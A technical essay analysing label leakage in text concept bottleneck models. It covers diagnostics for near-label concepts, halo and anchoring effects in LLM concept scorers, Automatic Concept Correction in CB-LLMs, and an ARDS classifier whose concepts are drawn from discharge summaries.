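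The audit also included 38 online raters, with at least three for each task. They rated every concept from 1 (heavy leakage, meaning the concept is roughly the answer to the task) to 5 (independent of the answer). On all ten tasks, the Text Bottleneck Model's concepts got lower average ratings than the features from Wang and colleagues' method. The gap was largest for world news, at 2.17 points, and sarcasm, at 1.93. Four of the six sarcasm concepts received the lowest possible rating: "mock sincerity", "subtle irony", "exaggerated emotional tone" and "emotional inconsistency". With so few raters per task, the size of any one gap is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain ten gaps in the same direction.

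### Where the three diagnostics part

Wang and colleagues use three diagnostics to check how closely a concept resembles the label: its correlation with the label, human ratings, and the similarity between its definition and the task question. For the third, they turn both texts into embeddings (lists of numbers that are similar for texts with related meanings) and measure how close the two lists are. On all three diagnostics, their own features resemble the label less overall than the Text Bottleneck Model's concepts do, but the diagnostics can give conflicting results for a single concept.

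Correlation depends on how good the scorer is at the task. Suppose the label holds for half the texts, the scorer says "yes" to half of them, and the scores match the label in a proportion $a$ of texts. The correlation is then

$$r=2a-1.$$

For the sports concept this gives $2(0.972)-1\approx 0.94$, the reported value. If a concept restates the label, $a$ is the scorer's accuracy at the task, and $r$ exceeds 0.60 only when the scorer is right more than 80 percent of the time. None of the sarcasm concepts has a correlation above 0.60, not even the four with the worst human ratings. This is probably because GPT-4o-mini is poor at recognising sarcasm in this dataset, where the label depends on what the writer intended. With $a$ at 0.713, "mock sincerity" would have a correlation of about 0.43.

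Butler and colleagues' home-equity task is a starker case, because Claude Haiku 4.5 did barely better than chance when asked directly who was at risk of default. A concept defined by the same question would simply restate the label, but its scores would have almost no correlation with it.

A concept that is distinct from the label can still correlate strongly with it. The highest correlation for any feature from Wang and colleagues' own method is 0.59, for "Standard bio template" in a set of loan applications. This feature is a fixed text pattern that identifies a standard form of biography. It clearly doesn't restate the label, but its correlation is only 0.01 below the limit. Concepts have to correlate with the label to be useful, so a limit on correlation also limits how informative a valid concept can be.

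Correlation also depends on how often a concept applies. If a phrase occurs in 10 percent of all texts and only in sports articles, its presence is enough to identify a sports article, but its correlation with the label is $\sqrt{0.1/0.9}\approx 0.33$. A long list of such phrases could cover the whole subject of sports while each phrase's correlation stayed well below 0.60. Wang and colleagues' method produced a median of 21.5 features per task, compared with 6 for the Text Bottleneck Model. Part of its advantage on this diagnostic may come from using narrower concepts.

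Comparing definitions avoids these problems because it requires no scores. Developers of image classifiers have done something similar for years. *Language in a Bottle* (2022) replaces class names that appear in concepts, so "leaves of the orange dahlia" becomes "leaves of the flower". It also deletes "a cake made of carrot" from the concepts for carrot cake. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) deletes any concept whose embedding similarity to a class name exceeds 0.85, since including the classes themselves "would defeat the purpose of an explanation". *Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis* (2025) applies the same cut-off to medical images, while *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) makes the filter optional.

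A concept can pass these filters because its name looks innocent, yet still contain the label. In *Actionable Interpretability for Churn Classification*, Sauter, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) built a Text Bottleneck Model for a European telecom company to predict from call transcripts whether a customer is cancelling. One of its concepts is "Relocation Mention", which sounds like a possible reason for cancelling. But one of the concept's answers is "Moving and canceling service", which gets the extreme score of −3. In their worked example, a customer who is moving house asks to cancel a subscription, and this concept contributes about seven times as much to the prediction as the only other concept with a nonzero score. A filter or a person checking only the concept names would miss this leak.

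Human ratings come closest to the definition of restatement, because people can judge whether two questions mean the same thing. But on the scale Wang and colleagues used, the top rating is for concepts independent of the answer, which would be useless for predicting the label. Raters who follow the scale literally will mark concepts down for being relevant. This may have happened to "exaggerated emotional tone", which got the worst rating even though people often exaggerate in earnest.

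### Hard cases

For borderline cases, a more useful test is whether a careful reader could score the concept without first deciding on the label, since no threshold on these diagnostics can resolve them.

When GPT-4 proposed "Customer Recommendation" as a concept for predicting the star ratings of Yelp reviews, the error dropped sharply. Recommendations and ratings can differ, since a reviewer might give three stars and still recommend the place to anyone in a hurry. If the concept covers only explicit recommendations, a reader can look for them in the text, and the concept doesn't just restate the rating. But if a review contains no recommendation and the scorer still has to decide whether the customer would recommend the place, the scorer can only go by the review's overall verdict.

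The worked example in the first version of Ludan and colleagues' paper is a restaurant review. The reviewer enjoyed a Mother's Day brunch, found the ambiance disappointing and thanked the restaurant, but did not recommend it to anyone. The score for "Customer Recommendation" is still +1. If the concept is defined as whether the customer would probably recommend the restaurant, that score is reasonable, but the concept nearly restates the rating. If it is defined as an explicit recommendation, the concept is sound, but the score is wrong in a way that suggests leakage.

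"Mock sincerity" restates the label "sarcastic", because a reader who has decided that the sincerity is fake has already decided that the text is sarcastic. By contrast, a reader can see that someone is praising something plainly unpleasant, such as a cancelled flight, before deciding whether the praise is serious.

A concept that describes a defining symptom usually doesn't restate the label. Doctors diagnose ARDS, the lung failure in Narain and colleagues' work, partly from low blood oxygen and from shadows on both lungs in a chest image. Both findings are part of the disease's definition, so they will correlate strongly with the diagnosis. But a radiologist can see the shadows without having decided whether the patient has ARDS, and heart failure can cause them too. If each finding is a separate concept, the classifier shows which criteria the patient meets, and a doctor would justify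 the diagnosis in much the same way. A concept restates the label when it combines all the criteria or consists of an overall impression of whether the patient has ARDS.

### When the near-label concept is the true reason

Removing near-label concepts can also make an explanation less truthful. An article belongs in the sports section because it is about athletes and teams. A classifier limited to final scores and league abbreviations may produce a worse explanation. *CEIR* (2023), a method for describing images by their concepts, deliberately keeps concepts related to the output classes.

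The telecom classifier lends this objection some support. Its most heavily weighted concept is "Provider Switch", at −2.85. A customer who is moving to a competitor is almost certainly cancelling, so the concept is close to the label. But the company can also learn from it why the customer is cancelling, which the label doesn't show, since another customer might be cancelling because of the price or a move abroad.

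Even a true reason has to add something to the label. Wang and colleagues point out that every concept score is itself a language model's classification, as opaque as the original label. Replacing the label with such a score is only worthwhile if the score is easier to check or more specific. By this standard, "mention of athlete or sports team" is better than its 0.94 correlation with the label suggests, because a reader can point to the athlete's name. "Global political and social issues" is less useful, even though it correlates less with the label, because checking it means doing most of the original classification task.

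"Service Modification Intent", the second-heaviest concept in the telecom classifier, is harder to defend than "Provider Switch". The company counts downgrades and partial cancellations as cancellations, so a customer's intention to modify the service is often the label itself. The company's own experts proposed this concept, which suggests that human review doesn't reliably remove restatement. Sauter and colleagues did not systematically evaluate the quality of the concepts, but they recommend that others do. Their error analysis shows that the seven concepts don't fully restate the label, because the classifier misses some customers who confirm a cancellation without giving a reason. Models that predict the label directly often classify those customers correctly.

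## How a guess at the label changes answers about other concepts

A model's score for a concept can depend on the label even when the two are quite distinct. Service quality is different from a star rating, for example, but a model may rate the service highly only because the reviewer sounds pleased overall. Psychologists call this the halo effect, in which an overall judgement shifts the ratings of separate attributes. Edward Thorndike described it in human raters in 1920. In a concept bottleneck, a halo is a form of label leakage if the overall judgement is also a guess at the label, as it usually is for star ratings, essay grades and other verdicts of quality. A guess at a label such as a news topic could also affect the answers, but it doesn't involve a good or bad impression, so research on halos is a weaker guide there.

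### A review that never mentions service

An invented restaurant review reads: "The lamb was the best I have eaten in years, and the bread came out warm. We will be back." To score the concept "Service Quality", a language model answers how the review describes the service. As in the Text Bottleneck Model, "positive" scores +1, "negative" −1 and any other answer 0.

The review doesn't mention the waiters or the wait, so a scorer that relies on the text labels service "not applicable". If the scorer relies instead on its impression that the reviewer is delighted, it labels service "positive" and could even cite "We will be back" as evidence. If service has a weight of 0.6 in the prediction layer, the "positive" label adds 0.6 stars to the predicted rating, and the explanation attributes to the service an increase that is due to the food.

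Such answers can leak a good deal without hurting concept accuracy much. Suppose half of all reviews don't mention service, and half of those are favourable. In 30 percent of these silent reviews the scorer answers with its own verdict on the review, which is right 90 percent of the time, and all its other answers are correct. For a silent review, a score of 0 then carries no information about the label, while +1 or −1 gives the verdict away. With $h$ again the uncertainty of a weighted coin, the leak in silent reviews is

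$$0.3\,\bigl(1-h(0.9)\bigr)\approx 0.16 \text{ bits},$$

or 0.08 bits averaged over all reviews. The scorer still gets 85 percent of its answers right.

A concept in a text bottleneck is a property of the text, and this text doesn't mention service. "Positive" would be a sensible guess if the question were how good the service was that evening, because a diner who means to come back probably had decent service. Soft scores make it easy to confuse that question with what the text says about service. A well-calibrated probability that the service was good *should* be higher for happy reviewers, so a scorer can leak the label by accurately estimating that probability instead of scoring the text.

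### Routes from the guess to the answer

A guess at the label probably affects a concept's score most easily when the review doesn't mention the concept, since nothing in the text contradicts the guess. Vague wording has a similar effect. "A lovely evening" might or might not cover the service, and the scorer has to decide with the rest of the review in mind. GPT-4's +1 for "Customer Recommendation" in the Mother's Day review may have come about this way.

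The prompt can also make the scorer more likely to guess the label. If it opens by explaining that the answers will be used to predict star ratings, the scorer may choose a rating before scoring the concepts. The Text Bottleneck Model leaves the task out of the prompt, but the scorer can still guess the label, because a question about the service in a restaurant review suggests what the classifier is for.

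The response options are another way a guess at the label can affect concept scores. When every concept has the options "positive" and "negative", the same two words also answer whether the reviewer liked the place, so a scorer with a strong overall impression can give it as the answer for each concept. Options such as "seated at once", "had to wait" and "not stated" match the overall verdict less closely. Both effects are supported mainly by argument, although experiments that show or hide the label in the prompt are relevant to the first.

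There is more evidence about scoring several concepts in one output. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. If the model has just written +1 for food, that +1 is part of its input when it scores service. When an earlier number pulls later ones towards it, the effect is called anchoring. It could affect Butler and colleagues' system, which scores ten concepts in a single call.

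Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, looked for anchoring in ratings of machine-written news summaries. GPT-4 rated each summary for coherence, consistency (whether it agrees with the article), fluency and relevance, in that order in a single output. The correlation between its coherence and consistency scores was 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. In a second experiment, GPT-3.5 rated coherence first, second, third or fourth. Its rank correlation with the experts was 0.400, 0.391, 0.359 and 0.368, respectively.

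Newer models still generate text in the same way, but the order effect is small and not quite steady. Later answers were worse, but they could have become worse without moving towards the earlier ones. The gap between 0.979 and 0.315 is far more striking, but it arises partly because the experts rated most summaries as highly consistent, and a correlation shrinks when one of the two ratings barely varies.

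### When attributes truly go together

Even a very high correlation between concept scores doesn't prove a halo, because the concepts themselves may be correlated. Restaurants that cook well often serve well too. Suppose half of all reviews are favourable, and that food and service each match the verdict in 80 percent of reviews, independently of each other once the verdict is fixed. The two concepts then agree in $0.8^2+0.2^2=68$ percent of reviews, which gives a correlation of 0.36 without any halo. If the scorer copies its verdict into half of its service answers, and that verdict is always right, the service score matches the verdict 90 percent of the time and the correlation between the two scores rises to 0.48. But a perfect scorer would also produce 0.48 in a city where good food and good service go together a little more often.

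*ICLE++* (2026) is a collection of persuasive essays scored on ten traits, each of which correlates with overall quality. The correlations range from 0.497 for thesis clarity to 0.718 for argument persuasiveness. Some correlation is expected, since being persuasive is part of what makes a persuasive essay good. But some of it could also be a halo effect, in which a scorer's overall impression of an essay influences the trait scores.

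*Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (Bannò, Knill and Gales, 2026) leaves the same ambiguity. It compares GPT-4.1's ratings of 140 essays, most of them by Asian learners of English, with reference scores from twelve consistent human raters. Each aspect of the writing had its own prompt, so GPT-4.1 could not anchor on earlier scores. Yet its overall score had a higher rank correlation with the reference for linguistic complexity (0.927) than its complexity score did (0.848). Bannò and colleagues note that either real correlations between the aspects or a halo could produce this pattern. In the human scores, the overall and complexity references had a correlation of 0.993. The raters had also given their overall score first, so the reference values may contain a halo of their own.

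One of their results counts against a strong halo effect in GPT-4.1. Its scores for the writer's willingness to communicate had a correlation of only 0.340 with the reference, compared with 0.910 for its overall scores. If GPT-4.1 had repeated its overall impression when asked about willingness, the correlation would have been close to 0.910. It was evidently rating something other than its overall impression, though perhaps not what the human raters meant by willingness.

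Bannò and colleagues then removed what an essay's ratings have in common. They put every aspect on the same scale, as $z_i$, and subtracted each from the essay's average $\mu$:

$$\Delta_i=\mu-z_i.$$

A large positive $\Delta_i$ means that the essay is weak on aspect $i$ relative to its other aspects. A scorer that copied one impression into every aspect would have $\Delta_i\approx 0$ for all of them and could not find any relative weaknesses. On a combined measure of precision and recall, where a random classifier gets about 12, GPT-4.1 averaged 33.7 at finding relative weaknesses and a single human rater averaged 31.4. GPT-4.1 did slightly worse than the human at finding relative strengths, with 32.0 against 34.6. Its answers about separate aspects therefore contain separate information, so any halo effect is only partial.

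### The essay-scoring audit of August 2026

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to measure the halo effect. Twelve language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, rated 977 Portuguese essays on five competencies, giving all five scores in one output. A statistical model predicted each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the rater and the difficulty of the competency. The residual is the difference between the actual score and the prediction. If an essay's residuals on different competencies tend to be high or low together, something other than its estimated quality connects them. Sunkavalli therefore measures the halo effect as the average correlation between these residuals, which was 0.26 across the twelve models and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

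The audit was preregistered, meaning that Sunkavalli had fixed the hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. One hypothesis was that the models would show more halo than trained human raters, by a margin of at least 0.10. They did, with 0.016 to spare. But the human raters in that comparison had scored other essays, in English, on other traits. Sunkavalli therefore had the models rate two sets of those English essays on the same traits as the humans, and analysed everyone's scores together. The direction reversed:

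| Essay set | Models, range | Models, median | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No model showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two humans in either set. Sunkavalli concludes that there is no credible evidence of excess halo in the models, but calls the question unresolved. Sunkavalli had not preregistered the matched check and ran it only after seeing the first result. The measure is also unstable. It gave the same human raters values between 0.00 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed them on their own, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when the analysis included the models.

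For a concept bottleneck, the audit's test of joint scoring is more useful than the comparison with humans. Teachers have plenty of halo, so a scorer can have less than a teacher and still leak. In the test, six of the cheaper models rated 125 of the Portuguese essays again, with a separate call for each competency. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models improved. Because the essays were the same, the true relationship between the competencies can't have changed, so scoring them together must have added to the correlation. Some of the drop may be noise, because separate calls give each score its own random variation, which lowers a correlation even if the scorer's impression has just as much influence as before. The remaining 0.16 could be halo that survives separate calls, or true structure that the statistical model missed.

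### Accuracy hides the difference

If joint scoring distorts answers, it might also make them less accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares joint scoring with separate scoring. In September 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judged 1,021 texts from nine collections that include human judgements. Each model answered about 5,000 questions twice, once with a separate request for each criterion and once with all of a text's criteria in a single request.

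Switching between separate and joint requests changed 24 percent of Luna's answers, 12 percent of Gemini's and 23 percent of DeepSeek's. Models also change some answers when they get an identical request twice, so Rao and Callison-Burch repeated the joint requests for a tenth of the texts. On those texts, switching methods changed more answers than repeating the request did, by 9.5 percentage points for Luna, 3.5 for Gemini and 10.3 for DeepSeek. The separate and joint runs were eight days apart, and an unannounced model update in between could account for part of the difference.

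Joint scoring barely changed accuracy, with a clear difference in only four of 27 comparisons (three models on nine collections). It raised accuracy by about six points each for Luna and Gemini on essays by English learners, but lowered it by 5.3 points for Luna on answers to general questions and by 4.5 points for Gemini on chatbot replies. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only the two gains were still significant by the main test.

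This does not rule out a halo from joint scoring. When attributes go together, an answer that matches the text's other answers is often right. Answering "positive" for service on this basis would be wrong for the review about the lamb, but right for a review that also briefly praises the waiters. Rao and Callison-Burch compared accuracy and changed answers, and neither measure shows whether a text's answers became more alike.

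### Changing one attribute and watching another

Separating a halo from a true correlation requires changing one concept while keeping the other fixed, most directly by editing the text. In the invented review, a researcher could replace the comments about the lamb and the bread with "The lamb was cold and the bread was stale. We won't be back." Neither version mentions the service, so the correct answer is "not applicable" both times. If the scorer picks "positive" for the first version and "negative" for the second, the difference can't come from anything about the service. Over many such pairs, the average difference in the service score measures the influence of the rest of the review.

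Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) ran a test of this kind in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* They made 18 kinds of change to each of 1,000 texts, each meant to damage one aspect of quality without affecting unrelated ones. For example, one altered summary begins "Josh want to buying a tablet", which should lower its score for grammar but not for agreement with the source. Human annotators checked which aspects each change ought to affect. Hu and colleagues report that the models, even GPT-4, confused the aspects. They had already seen signs of this in GPT-3.5, which commented on other aspects in its explanations when it was supposed to rate only one.

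*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) reports a broader experiment. In its halo test, a model rates one attribute of something a manager has to assess, on a scale from 1 to 7. It then rates the same attribute again after reading a good or bad description of a different, supposedly independent attribute. The score is the change in the rating divided by the larger of the two ratings, and is positive if the rating moves in the direction of the added description. Across 1,000 such tests per model, all 20 models had a positive average score. These averages ranged from 0.14 to 0.53, with a mean of 0.34, while random answers gave −0.02. For comparison, a rating that rises from 4 to 6 scores 0.33.

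Malberg and colleagues controlled the text given to the model, so a correlation in existing texts can't explain their result. It is the best evidence here that favourable information about one thing raises a model's rating of another. But the things described as "independent" may be related. A company with excellent customer support may well have better products too, so a slightly higher rating could be a fair inference. The models are also from 2024 or earlier, and their task was to rate something for a manager, which differs from reporting what a text contains.

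Newer models may be better at judging attributes separately. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 21 models compared pairs of chatbot responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail, with a separate question for each attribute, and also chose an overall winner. Among 19 of the models (the other two had a severe bias towards one position), pairs of models agreed on 91.9 percent of attribute judgements when they chose the same winner and on 85.9 percent when they chose different ones. If the overall preference dictated the attribute answers, models that chose different winners should have disagreed about most attributes.

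That limits how strong a halo can be when models judge attributes one at a time. However, Cao and colleagues counted a judgement only if the model gave the same definite answer with the two responses in either order, which leaves out many of the hard cases where an impression would matter most. When two models chose different winners, they still agreed 91.5 percent of the time about which response was more harmful, but only 64.2 percent about which was more factually accurate. The disagreement about accuracy could reflect a halo, or it could be why the models chose different winners.

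None of these experiments used the concept scores of a working bottleneck. A brief search found no study that varies a scorer's guess at the label, keeps all the text's information about a concept fixed, and measures whether the concept score changes. The closest work on bottleneck scores, *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), compares how well true and predicted concept values predict the label. A gap between the two can reveal leakage in the bottleneck as a whole, but a guess at the label is only one possible cause.

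## Pipelines that hand the label to the concept scores

Some pipelines supply the label in the scoring prompt, in the text itself, or in the target values that a network learns to reproduce. By contrast, a scorer that reads only the review has to predict the label before that prediction can affect its other answers.

Where the label enters the pipeline determines whether an ordinary test would expose the problem. If a developer includes each training text's label in the scoring prompt, the scores will predict the label very well in training but much worse on new texts, whose labels nobody knows yet, so the developer will soon notice. (A prompt that only names the task gives the same hint for new texts as for old ones.) If the texts contain the label, new texts will contain it too, and test accuracy will stay high. Test accuracy will also stay high if the label is in the training targets.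 The finished network isn't given the label, but it has learned to infer it from the text and express it through its concept scores.

### Automatic Concept Correction

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, put the label in the training targets. They turn RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, into a concept bottleneck. First they ask ChatGPT for concepts one class at a time, so every concept belongs to a class from the start. For unfavourable Yelp reviews, the prompt gives four examples, including "Overpriced" and "Unprofessional service", and asks for 100 more features that are often present in such reviews. The prompt for favourable reviews gives examples such as "Delicious food" and "Outstanding service".

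The scorer is an embedding model. The score $S_i(x)$ is the dot product of the embeddings of the text $x$ and the concept $c_i$, so it is high when the two are close in meaning. Scoring 560,000 Yelp reviews on 248 concepts this way takes about 1.6 hours. The label enters these scores through a line of code. Because the scorer is an embedding model, the system is poor evidence about halos in language models that answer questions.

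That line is Automatic Concept Correction. With $y$ for the label of a training text and $\mathcal{M}(c_i)$ for the class that concept $i$ came from, the corrected score is

$$S_i^{\text{ACC}}(x)=\begin{cases}S_i(x) & \text{if } S_i(x)>0 \text{ and } \mathcal{M}(c_i)=y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The table below shows how the correction works on invented raw scores for an invented favourable review, "The lobster was superb and worth the trip, but the prices are outrageous." The last column shows what would happen if the same review had the opposite label.

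| Concept | Class it came from | Raw score | Corrected, label favourable | Corrected, label unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delicious food | favourable | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Outstanding service | favourable | −0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Overpriced | unfavourable | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Unprofessional service | unfavourable | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |

For the favourable review, the correction removes an incorrect score for unprofessional service, which the reviewer didn't mention. It also deletes a correct score for the reviewer's complaint about the prices.

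Every score left after the correction belongs to a concept from the text's own class, so anyone who sees the corrected scores can determine the label. These scores are the training targets, and their leakage is the maximum possible, $I(S;Y\mid C)=H(Y\mid C)$ in the notation of the conditional definition.

RoBERTa and a new concept layer on top of it then learn to reproduce these targets from the text alone, and a linear prediction layer learns to predict the label from the concept layer's output. When the finished classifier reads a new review, nobody supplies a label and no correction takes place. But the concept layer has learned that "Overpriced" should be zero whenever a review is favourable, so to reproduce its targets it has to work out whether the review is favourable. If it minimised squared error, its ideal output for concept $i$ would be

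$$\max(S_i(x),0)\times P(y=\mathcal{M}(c_i)\mid x),$$

the raw score times the probability that the text belongs to the concept's class. (Sun and colleagues train with a different measure of similarity, so this is only an approximation.) If the lobster review is 95 percent likely to be favourable, "Overpriced" gets $0.47\times 0.05\approx 0.02$. In a review with the same complaint about prices but an even chance of either verdict, it would get about 0.24. That is a halo effect produced by the training method.

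### Whether the correction removes errors

Accuracy rises on all four datasets. SST2 contains film reviews, and DBpedia contains encyclopedia entries in 14 classes. For comparison, Sun and colleagues built a bottleneck from Llama 3's answers about the concepts, using 1,000 texts per dataset.

| Classifier | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck without correction | 0.9012 | 0.9312 | 0.9009 | 0.9831 |
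| Bottleneck with correction | 0.9407 | 0.9806 | 0.9453 | 0.9928 |
| Bottleneck from Llama 3's answers | 0.9270 | 0.9534 | 0.8972 | 0.9843 |
| RoBERTa, predicting the label directly | 0.9462 | 0.9778 | 0.9508 | 0.9917 |

Sun and colleagues take the gain as a sign that the correction repairs inaccurate scores. The embedding model gives many concepts a small positive score for no good reason, and these scores may not match a person's judgment. *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (Sun, Oikarinen and Weng, 2024), an earlier workshop version, adds that the correction draws on ChatGPT's knowledge of which concepts go with which class, happens before training and uses no information about the test set.

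All of that is true, and the test accuracies are genuine. For topics, the correction is probably right most of the time, since an article about a plant doesn't give an artist's date of birth. The Llama 3 results also support the diagnosis. Llama 3's answers led to higher accuracy than the uncorrected scores on three of the four datasets, despite covering only 1,000 texts, so the embedding scores probably had room for improvement. However, Llama 3's answers may also contain guesses.

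ChatGPT was asked only for features that are *often present* in unfavourable reviews, but the correction treats them as *never present* in favourable ones. The correction would improve accuracy even if every score it deleted had been right. Without it, the labels are used only to train the final linear layer, and RoBERTa learns to imitate the embedding model. With it, RoBERTa trains on targets that contain the label, much as it does when a developer fine-tunes it to predict the label directly, so it is unsurprising that the two methods perform about equally well.

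A better check would be to have people score the concepts in mixed reviews and see whether the correction brings the model's scores closer to the human ones. Sun and colleagues instead asked crowd workers about the finished classifier, in two tasks. In the first, workers saw a concept and the five texts on which it scored highest, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the texts matched the concept. Ratings averaged 4.12 for the corrected bottleneck and 2.75 for the one built from Llama 3's answers. In the second, workers saw the five concepts that contributed most to a prediction in each of two models and chose the better explanation. Half of the answers favoured the corrected bottleneck. In the workshop version, workers also preferred explanations with the correction to those without it.

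The study was small, with five concepts per dataset in the first task and five texts per dataset in the second. Ratings were also lenient, since randomly chosen texts averaged 3.15 in the workshop version. More importantly, neither task tests for the error the correction would cause. The texts with the highest scores for "Overpriced" will be angry reviews that complain about prices, even if the concept layer ignores the same complaint in happy reviews. In the second task, the form showed the predicted label above each explanation, and one reason workers could tick was that an explanation was more relevant to the prediction. An explanation containing only unfavourable concepts fits an unfavourable prediction, whether or not the reviewer mentioned any of them.

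Some of the explanations that Sun and colleagues print contain things the reviewer never mentioned. One Yelp reviewer is angry that a $25 haircut now costs $32, and the top five concepts are "Inefficient payment systems", "Excessive fees", "Excessive ads", "Low-quality materials used" and "No valet service". Another liked a restaurant's sushi and its helpful staff, and the list includes "Engaging podcasts". The lists show only concepts that pushed towards the predicted label, so their favourable or unfavourable tone means little. But a high score for podcasts in a review of a sushi meal can't come from a mention of podcasts. The score may reflect the concept layer's prediction of the label, or the embedding scores may be poor. The uncorrected bottleneck's scores for the same reviews would help to tell which.

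One example also suggests that the concept layer doesn't fully follow its targets. A real reviewer loved the lobster tails but was shocked by the prices, and the classifier predicted an unfavourable review. When Sun and colleagues deleted the concept "Overpriced", the prediction switched to favourable, mainly because of "Amazing flavors" and "Generous portion sizes". Both concepts had therefore been active even when the classifier predicted an unfavourable review.

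Deleting the "Overpriced" score switched 2,726 test predictions from unfavourable to favourable. A separate language model classified 79 percent of those reviews as strongly implying overpricing, so the score evidently responds to prices. In the other 564 reviews, the score made the prediction unfavourable even though that model did not find overpricing strongly implied.

*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, which works with images, uses the same step as a remedy for leakage. It annotates each training image only with concepts listed for the image's own class, and argues that this reduces leakage because irrelevant concepts can no longer carry information about the class. It tests this by removing the most important concepts and checking whether accuracy collapses, as it should if the classifier relies on them. But accuracy could collapse just as fast if the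 concepts were merely proxies for the class.

Definitions of leakage can also exclude this case. The one in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* doesn't count information already in the concept labels as leakage, even if the training pipeline put class information in them.

### Diagnoses stated in the input text

The classifier that Narain and colleagues built for ARDS, a form of lung failure, has a different problem. It is meant to find past intensive-care patients who had ARDS, since MIMIC-IV, the hospital database the researchers used, doesn't record this reliably. The researchers selected 1,953 adults who had needed breathing support and had low blood oxygen for several days. An expert clinician read each patient's notes, radiology reports and heart scans, and judged that 1,030 had ARDS.

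The classifier has 14 concepts from tabular data, mostly scores for how badly each organ was failing, and a neural network learns to predict these. Another eight come from Llama 3, which answers yes/no questions about the written records:

- From discharge summaries: pneumonia, aspiration (inhaling food or fluid), pancreatitis, cardiac arrest, lung injury from a transfusion, and the overall impression of whether the patient had ARDS.
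- From radiology reports: shadows on both lungs.
- From heart scans, and if necessary the discharge summary: heart failure.

Llama 3 reads long records in chunks, and a "yes" for any chunk sets the concept to 1. The prompt for pneumonia doesn't mention ARDS or the purpose of the classifier, and only the overall impression restates the label.

The diagnosis can still reach Llama 3 through the discharge summary, which a doctor writes when the patient leaves. Narain and colleagues chose these summaries partly because they contain the final diagnoses. If the doctor wrote that the patient had ARDS caused by pneumonia, Llama 3 only has to repeat it. The stated diagnosis could also affect its answers to the other questions where the summary is vague.

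Whether this is a fault depends on what the classifier is for. A written diagnosis is good evidence for sorting old records, but it can't help a doctor recognise ARDS in a patient who is still in intensive care, because the summary doesn't exist yet. Narain and colleagues plan to train on time-limited data for this reason. For old records, Llama 3's finding that the doctors had diagnosed ARDS may be a sound basis for a label, but it still doesn't explain which of the patient's symptoms justified the diagnosis.

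### How much the ARDS question contributes

Narain and colleagues report a gain of 8 to 10 percent from Llama 3's concepts. Accuracy in the bottleneck model rose from 0.69 to 0.79. Missed cases of ARDS fell from 77 to 22, while false alarms rose from 46 to 55. Logistic regression, random forests and other standard models gained about as much from the same eight answers, so the improvement comes from the information in the answers, not the bottleneck design.

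It would be easy to assume that the overall impression of ARDS is responsible. Narain and colleagues also ran the classifier with only one of Llama 3's concepts at a time:

| Concepts from Llama 3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.69 |
| Overall impression of ARDS only | 0.73 |
| Pneumonia only | 0.76 |
| All eight | 0.79 |

Pneumonia alone gives the classifier seven of the ten points, and the other seven concepts together, including the impression of ARDS, add only three. Narain and colleagues say that removing any single concept lowers performance, but they give no figures for a classifier that lacks only the ARDS question. Its exact contribution is therefore unknown, but it can hardly account for most of the gain. If the summaries usually stated the right diagnosis and Llama 3 repeated it, that question alone should also have raised accuracy far above 73 percent. Doctors often fail to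 recognise or document ARDS, which limits how much of the label the summaries can reveal.

The pneumonia answers need a closer look. Pneumonia is a common cause of ARDS, so a correct answer should help. But when Narain and colleagues compared Llama 3's answers with expert annotations, they found that it caught 97 percent of pneumonia cases and that only 56 percent of its "yes" answers were right. Since 39.8 percent of patients had pneumonia, Llama 3 must have said "yes" for

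$$\frac{0.97\times 0.398}{0.56}\approx 69\text{ percent}$$

of patients, including about half of those without pneumonia. If these false positives are spread evenly, they are only noise. If they fall mainly on patients with ARDS, the score for pneumonia leaks the label. The rule that one "yes" is enough could explain many of them without any leakage, because a long record offers many chances for an error. All it would take to find out is to count the false positives separately for patients with and without ARDS. The paper doesn't break them down this way.

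### Why independent notes don't settle the matter

Narain and colleagues argue that the notes reduce leakage because doctors wrote them independently of the labelling. Concepts drawn from the notes should therefore be less likely to depend on the label once the input is known.

The labelling did not influence the notes, because nobody wrote a discharge summary with this study in mind. However, the clinician who assigned the labels read the same kinds of records as Llama 3, so anything in those records about ARDS could influence both the label and the concept scores.

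The claim about dependence fails in a different way. If "the input" means the tabular data, the results contradict the claim. The answers improved every model, but they would have had little to add if they contained no information about the label beyond what was already in the tabular data. If "the input" means the notes, the claim is true but uninformative, because it holds for any scorer that sees only the notes, even one that copies the stated diagnosis into all eight answers.

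The second argument is about mutual information, which rose from 0.08 to 0.21 when Narain and colleagues added the concepts from Llama 3. They read this as a reduction in leakage. But the two quantities they compare are the true label and the *predicted* label, so no concept appears in the calculation. For two equally common classes and a classifier that is right with probability $a$ in each, this mutual information is

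$$I(Y;\hat{Y})=1-h(a),$$

which depends only on accuracy. It is about 0.11 bits at 69 percent and 0.26 bits at 79 percent, so the reported rise is roughly what the gain in accuracy implies. Leakage would increase it too. The classifier with 25 irrelevant concepts about things like the weather was right 85 percent of the time, which gives 0.39 bits. By this reading, it would leak less than the ARDS classifier.

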